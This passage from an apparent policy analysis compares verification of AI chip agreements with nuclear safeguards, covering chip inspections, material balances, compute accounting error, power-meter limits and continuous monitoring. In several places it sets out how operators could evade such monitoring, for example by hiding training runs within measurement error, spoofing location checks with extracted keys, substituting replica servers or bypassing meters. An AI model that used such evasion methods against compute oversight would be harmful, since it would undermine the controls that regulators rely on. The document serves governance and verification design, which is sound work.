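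Scher and colleagues argue that risk comes from "the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their proportion", so they reject a goal based on shares. The IAEA takes the same view of plutonium. Basing the goal on an absolute number removes the main advantage of sampling a large stock of chips.

### What would inspections involve?

Baker's plan is the most detailed early comparison with nuclear inspections. Inspectors would pick random serial numbers from a site's list, and the operator would have to show them those chips. Because an operator could claim that a missing chip had just been shipped elsewhere, Baker suggests that sites keep each chip for a minimum period, as some nuclear plants do with material that inspectors may want to check. Inspectors would also look for tampering and use cameras to detect chips leaving between visits.

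In the check Shavit describes, the inspector confirms the chip's serial number, reads its record of activity and looks for physical damage that might indicate tampering. Owners who did not want inspectors in their data centres could send the selected chips to a neutral site. Shavit prefers physical checks to relying on the chip's own reports, because an owner with unlimited access to a chip could eventually defeat its security.

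Export inspectors would first need a better list of the chips at each site. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, has records of how many chips went to each buyer, but these do not show what is at a site now. Only certain approved data centres have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Without such a log, an inspector cannot draw a proper random sample, but can still notice that a building is too small for the chips it should contain.

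The bureau could also ask owners to send in randomly chosen chips. It would name a serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. This saves the inspector a trip and makes it easy to select each chip independently, which avoids the problem with racks. Asking for 300 chips from a stock of a million would add little to the roughly 4,500 that owners would replace in a normal year. Asking for 15,000 from 5 million would be a greater burden, at two-thirds of normal replacements.

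A returned chip was probably in the right country, but it may not have been in the declared building. An owner with a secret data centre nearby could take the chip from there. To reduce this risk, Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use established shipping companies. Returns may therefore be enough for export controls, but a treaty that restricts where chips may operate would need visits as well.

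### What would inspections cost?

Shavit calculated that finding a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world would take 232,000 checks a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. With today's estimated total of 44 million H100-equivalents, the same calculation gives about 340,000 checks a year and 340 inspectors. These figures leave out support staff, travel and the cost of preparing the chips to keep records.

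Baker made his estimate for a far larger stock, 2.5 billion chips. Detecting a violation with 90% probability would take 58,000 checks a year if it involved 100,000 chips, or 580,000 if it involved 10,000. For the 20 million chips that exist now, the same method gives about 460 and 4,600 checks. Both are far fewer than the roughly 140,000 items that Baker estimated the IAEA examines in its yearly inventory checks.

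Baker also estimated the cost of interrupting work. If each check put 100 chips out of use for a day, inspections would cost at most 0.006% of world output, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections. He deliberately assumed the extreme case that AI chips produced all of the world's output, so the real cost should be much lower. He describes all these figures as extremely rough.

The estimates are encouraging for violations that involve tens of thousands of chips, but they do not show that inspections would be cheap for the much smaller groups covered by the draft treaty. Avellar and Grunewald consider visits effective but too expensive for routine use, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. They say the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for the Bureau of Industry and Security in fiscal 2027 would not fully close the bureau's resource gap, so they suggest that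 private auditors could do much of the work.

### Chips that were never on the list

Inspectors who randomly sample chips from a register can discover that listed chips are missing, but this method won't reveal unlisted ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If a country left smuggled chips out of its first declaration, inspectors could account for every declared chip they sampled without detecting the omission.

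Inspectors can find some unlisted chips by picking a chip in a server room and looking for its serial number on the list, as Baker proposes. If 10,000 unlisted chips were mixed in with a million others, 300 random checks would again have a 95% chance of finding at least one. To choose chips at random, inspectors would need access to every room where chips might be.

This does not help find undeclared buildings. Baker, Kulp and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips as a separate task from checking known ones. Interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies could help with that search. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, partly from their size and power use. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult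 to find.

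## When would AI hardware need continuous accounting instead of sampling?

Random sampling is suitable when a rule concerns how many chips someone has and the chips mostly stay in place. When chips move, inspectors face some of the same difficulties as in nuclear plants, because chips can drop out of the records in transit. They face others when the rule limits how much computation the chips perform, because they then have to measure computation instead of counting chips.

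### A balance for chips

A chip changes hands many times and can go missing at any stage. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia sells some AI chips directly to the companies that use them, some to server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and some to distributors. The distributors usually sell to resellers, many of them small firms around the world.

| Stage | Records that should match | How a chip can go missing |
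|---|---|---|
| Factory | Production list and sales list | Someone leaves it off the production list |
| Server builder or reseller | Seller's invoice and buyer's receipt | A reseller passes it to a forbidden buyer |
| Shipment | Carrier's tracking data and delivery log | Someone diverts it and forges the papers |
| Installation | Delivery log and rack inventory | A replica takes its place |
| Failure and repair | Owner's return form and repairer's receipt | It never reaches the repairer |
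| Scrap | Owner's inventory and proof of destruction | Someone sells it and destroys another object |

The material balance for nuclear plants has a direct counterpart:

missing chips = B + R − S − X − E

B is the number of chips at the start of the period, R is the number received, S is the number that registered recipients confirm receiving, X is the number with proof of destruction, and E is the number at the end.

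Suppose an owner has 1,000,000 chips and replaces 5% of them in a year. It installs 50,000 new chips and removes 50,000 old ones. It can prove that 30,000 of those went back to the manufacturer and that 15,000 were destroyed, but it has no proof for the other 5,000, a tenth of the removals. The balance is

1,000,000 + 50,000 − 30,000 − 15,000 − 1,000,000 = 5,000

Most of these 5,000 chips are probably scrap, but a thief could hide thousands of working chips among them. If they were all H100s, they could reach the draft treaty's training limit of 10^24 operations in two to three days. In a world stock of 20 million chips, the same rates would leave 100,000 unaccounted for every year. (Unless a source is named, the calculations in this section are original.)

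In a nuclear plant, measurement error alone can produce a MUF of tens of kilograms, and nobody can identify which grams are missing. The 5,000 missing chips, by contrast, can be listed by serial number. The owner can remove a chip from the list by finding a repair receipt or proof of destruction, and no measurement error prevents the list from reaching zero.

The owner has to trace unexplained removals promptly, because they otherwise accumulate at 5,000 a year. Reconciling the records every two weeks would find about 190 each time, and staff could trace those while the carrier and repairer still had the paperwork.

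Serial numbers help only if they belong to the right objects. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, replica servers stood in for equipment that had gone to China. Counting the replicas would have overstated E in the balance, so nothing would have appeared missing. Substitution is also possible when chips are scrapped. A working chip can prove its identity with its secret key, but a dead one may be unable to, so someone could have a counterfeit destroyed and keep the real chip unless an official examined the object closely first.

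Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and ownership of randomly chosen chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction. They expect chips already in use to be harder to cover. Avellar and Grunewald would also trace only a sample of chips through the export documents, because they consider it infeasible to follow every chip across many companies and countries. Under US rules, a manufacturer is generally not responsible for what later buyers do unless it knows that a reseller intends to divert the chips. Tracking every chip would therefore require a new rule that every owner report each handover.

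### How many chips leave their racks?

The 5% in the example is an assumption, and published failure data fit a wide range of rates. The lowest rate comes from the American supercomputing centre that replaced about 0.45% of its chips a year. At that rate, if a tenth of removals again went undocumented, an owner of a million chips would have only 450 removals a year without proof of disposal.

Failures are much more common than replacements. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) estimates that a training run on 100,000 chips fails every 18 minutes, or about 29,000 times a year. In an earlier run on about 32,000 chips, only about a third of the interruptions came from the chips themselves or their built-in memory. If the larger run had the same share and every such fault led to a replacement, the owner would replace about 9%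 of its chips a year.

The true share should be lower, because many chips work again after a restart. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It also cites a study of a 256-chip system in which restarting the software resolved 73%. But newer chips may fail more often. One operator found uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as frequent on H100s as on the older A100s, possibly because H100s have more memory.

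These figures exclude working chips that owners sell or scrap to make room for newer ones. A scheme would need separate data on those chips because they are worth more to a smuggler than broken ones.

Repairs also take chips out of an inspector's sight. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many of the faults needing repair by the vendor. If 2% of a million chips were sent away each month and each repair took a month, 20,000 chips would be off site at any time. An inspector who sampled only the racks could not tell these chips from stolen ones.

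New chips are a larger moving stock. If the world's 20 million chips double in nine months, manufacturers must deliver more than 2 million a month on average. If each chip takes two months to get from the factory to a working rack, more than 4 million are on the way at any time. These chips are like the solution in a plant's pipes, because visits to the factory and the data centre would both miss them. But chips do not mix together as solution does, so matching the sender's serial numbers with the receiver's would show exactly which ones failed to arrive.

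Even so, chips move slowly compared with plutonium. The reprocessing plant in the earlier example handles 25 times its stock every year, while a chip owner might replace 5% of its stock. If the rule only limits possession, prompt records and occasional random checks should be enough for the installed chips.

### When the rule limits computation

Some rules would limit how chips are used. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. An owner could break such a rule without moving any chips.

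The inspector then needs a balance for computation:

undeclared computation = computation performed − declared computation

Take a site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of that speed on average. Over a year, they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 operations

If the inspector can measure this total with a standard deviation of 5%, the uncertainty is about 6 × 10^25 operations. The smallest hidden amount the inspector can reliably detect is then about 2 × 10^26 operations, by the 3.29-sigma rule.

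Companies can train leading models with less than that. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. Some of these set new performance records, as Radar Digital reports in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). An operator could therefore hide the training of such a model within the measurement error of one large site. The table shows how the inspector's chance of detection depends on that error, with a 5% false alarm probability.

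| Error in the yearly total | Hidden amount detectable with 95% probability | Chance of detecting 10^26 | Chance of detecting 10^25 | Chance of detecting 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 × 10^26 | 48% | 7% | 5% |
| 1% | 4.1 × 10^25 | Over 99% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 4.1 × 10^24 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 20% |
| 0.02% | 8.3 × 10^23 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 99% |

To detect a run of 10^24 operations with 95% probability, the inspector would need an error of at most 0.024%. This is close to the 0.03% that inspectors at Rokkasho would need to detect 8 kg of plutonium in a year's throughput.

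Kaplan's figure prompted a debate about whether governments can verify limits on computation. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the figure "really bad news" for most such proposals and noted that it includes the later stages of training. The user Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Both can be right, but a rule aimed only at the largest runs would miss many capable models.

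Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers start at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home's *Anthropic says most Claude models this year were trained with under 10^26 FLOPs* (2026). Companies could easily report their own runs at this level, but an inspector with a 5% error at the example site would have only a 7% chance of detecting a hidden run of that size.

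Shorter accounting periods help more with AI hardware than in a reprocessing plant. Nobody can store unused computation, so the balance has no opening or closing inventory to add error. If someone hid 10^25 operations within one month, a monthly balance with a 5% error would detect them about 60% of the time. But if someone spread the same amount evenly over the year, and the error had the same cause every month, the chance of detection would still be 7%. Near-real-time accountancy has the same weakness against protracted diversion.

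### Can anyone measure computation from outside?

Chip-hours, the number of hours chips are active, are fairly easy to count. Electricity meters can show when servers are running, and the industry already uses chip-hours for billing. Working out how many operations a chip performed in an hour is much harder. Baker and colleagues note that a chip may run at anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of its top speed, depending on the task and how well engineers have programmed it.

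One proposed method is to calculate how many chip-hours the declared work would take an efficient operator, and to require an explanation for any extra. The chips at the example site were active for 876 million chip-hours. If the inspector thinks an efficient operator would reach 45% of top speed, the declared work should have taken only 779 million. This operator is honest and just slower than expected, but the extra 97 million chip-hours would be enough for about 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

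Underestimating efficiency is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the inspector assumes 40% efficiency and the operator secretly reaches 45%, the operator can complete all its declared work and perform 1.6 × 10^26 further operations in the same number of hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators reach the expected efficiency, so that the inspector can assume a high figure without causing false alarms. They also propose comparing each job's power use and other physical traces with the expected pattern, but an operator might be able to imitate that pattern in fewer chip-hours.

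Power use is the most direct outside evidence of computation, since every operation takes energy. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much computation an operator could hide from an inspector who has a perfect power meter.

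The inspector has to accept any power reading that an honest but wasteful operator could produce. A dishonest operator can therefore run its declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. As a share of the machine's full capacity, the energy available limits the hidden work to

h(r_high − r_low)/r_hidden + ΔE/(r_hidden × C)

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, and r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per operation that this work could plausibly need. r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation, ΔE is the uncertainty about energy for uses such as cooling and idle chips, and C is the machine's full capacity in operations. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. More of it fits if it uses a faster number format. An A100, for example, can perform 8-bit integer operations twice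 as fast as common 16-bit ones.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on A100 chips. In the worst case, the power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because it counts capacity in the slower format. It is an upper bound that combines the worst value of each range, and possibly no real schedule could reach it, but they found one that hid at least 41%. The bound fell to 5.9% with the strictest extra measures they considered, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work under the conditions observed at the site.

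The example site's full capacity is about 3.2 × 10^27 operations a year. If the same shares applied there, the strictest measures would still leave room for 1.9 × 10^26 hidden operations, and the 41% schedule would hide about as much computation as the operator declared. A more accurate meter would not help, because the calculation already assumes a perfect one. Real meters add their own error, which is about 5% for Nvidia's built-in power readings, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026).

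### Monitoring between inspections

Researchers have proposed several ways to monitor chips continuously. They correspond loosely to the tank gauges and frequent balances of a reprocessing plant.

| Method | What inspectors learn | How developed it is |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Roughly where a working chip is | Prototype for the H100; Nvidia is developing its own version |
| Power meters | Active chip-hours and a loose limit on computation | Meters exist, but not a reliable way to infer computation |
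| Network taps | A sample of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Reports signed by the chip | Which code and data produced a result | Limited open-source version; not secure against states |
| Audited company reports | How a company divides its chip-hours among uses | Detailed proposal; Anthropic has published initial figures |

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second can be at most 150 km away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed a US House committee unanimously in March 2026.

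The location check cannot locate a chip that is switched off, so it misses chips in warehouses and in transit, where smugglers may take them. Operators could also distort its results by using unusual network routes or taking control of a server. Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's secret key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could answer the check from another location. The check also does not show what a chip is computing, so it cannot enforce a limit on computation.

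Network taps come closer to doing so. They record random samples of the traffic between chips, and inspectors check whether the samples fit the declared work. Some designs add a secure processor to each chip, which can also save copies of the chip's memory. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. But a tap is useful only if the operator leaves the traffic unencrypted or shares the key. To give the tap access to all the traffic, engineers would also have to modify communication hardware that is sometimes in the same package as the chip.

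Chips could also sign a record of each job, which an inspector could check without seeing the model. Baker and colleagues think that methods built into the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because they observe the computation directly. The obstacle is that inspectors would have to trust the chip. Intel reported that researchers had found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its rival AMD's security features of this kind in 2024. A government that controls both the chip's designer and its owner would have more ways to tamper with the chip.

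Company reports could start sooner because they need no new hardware. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job in chip-hours and publish a summary about every two weeks. An outside auditor would check it, and the company would describe perhaps 30 projects, chosen at random from those it says do not make AI more capable. They argue that the basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Six percent of the example site's yearly computation is 7.6 × 10^25 operations. Such reports could therefore show a large shift in how a company uses its chips but could not rule out one hidden training run.

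Anthropic has voluntarily begun something similar. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it published how it divides its computing power and said it planned to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data.

### Secrecy, tampering and cost

Companies and governments would worry that monitoring devices could steal models or sabotage data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on simple, open designs and inspect randomly chosen devices for hidden functions. Inspectors could read the results on site under supervision, as the IAEA sometimes does. They could also rerun parts of the declared work in a small data centre that both sides guard, though Scher and Thiergart call a facility that both sides trust "a tall order".

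An operator could bypass even a simple power meter with a hidden cable or generator, so inspectors would also need cameras, seals and checks of the building. Kimpson and colleagues prefer meters outside the chip because the readings do not pass through hardware or software that the operator controls.

Cost depends mainly on how precise the measurements must be. One meter per chip would require 100,000 devices at the example site and might require changes to the servers. With 72 chips to a rack, one meter per rack would take only about 1,400, but the readings would also include other equipment, which adds error. Baker and colleagues conclude that outside monitoring is best suited to cases where a small undeclared share is acceptable, but at a site of this size, a few percent is enough to train a capable model.

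### Which nuclear lessons apply to chips?

Engineers at Rokkasho had to add authentication to instruments after installing them, which raised the cost. Retrofitting AI chips could be much more expensive, since software updates cannot fix most hardware security flaws. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. If governments might want signed reports in five years, chip designers would have to start building suitable security features well before then.

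The dispute over shared instruments also applies to AI chips. A chip's own record of its work is like a tank gauge owned by the plant's operator. A separate meter is more independent but provides less information. Using both would help only if no single fault could make both wrong. At Rokkasho, one faulty tank reading can cause this kind of shared error.

Other difficulties at nuclear plants have no close counterpart in computing. Computation leaves no hold-up, the material that stays behind in a plant's pipes, and uncertainty about how much computation a chip has done doesn't come from a physical limit on measurement. A counter on the chip could record every operation exactly, and inspectors could rely on it if they had reason to trust it. Better security could therefore remove an error that would remain even with better power meters.

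Inspectors can reweigh a can of plutonium a month later, but they cannot measure last month's computation unless someone recorded it at the time. If the operator has saved enough data, inspectors can rerun part of a declared job and check whether they get about the same result. A match shows that the declared work could have produced the model, but not that the chips did nothing else.

Plant designers can make accounting easier by using fewer pipes and keeping less material in process. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar change for data centres. Operators would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Operators could still run models for users within each group, but could not efficiently train a large model across groups. Inspectors would then check the cables and count the chips in each group, and depend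 much less on measuring how much the chips had computed.
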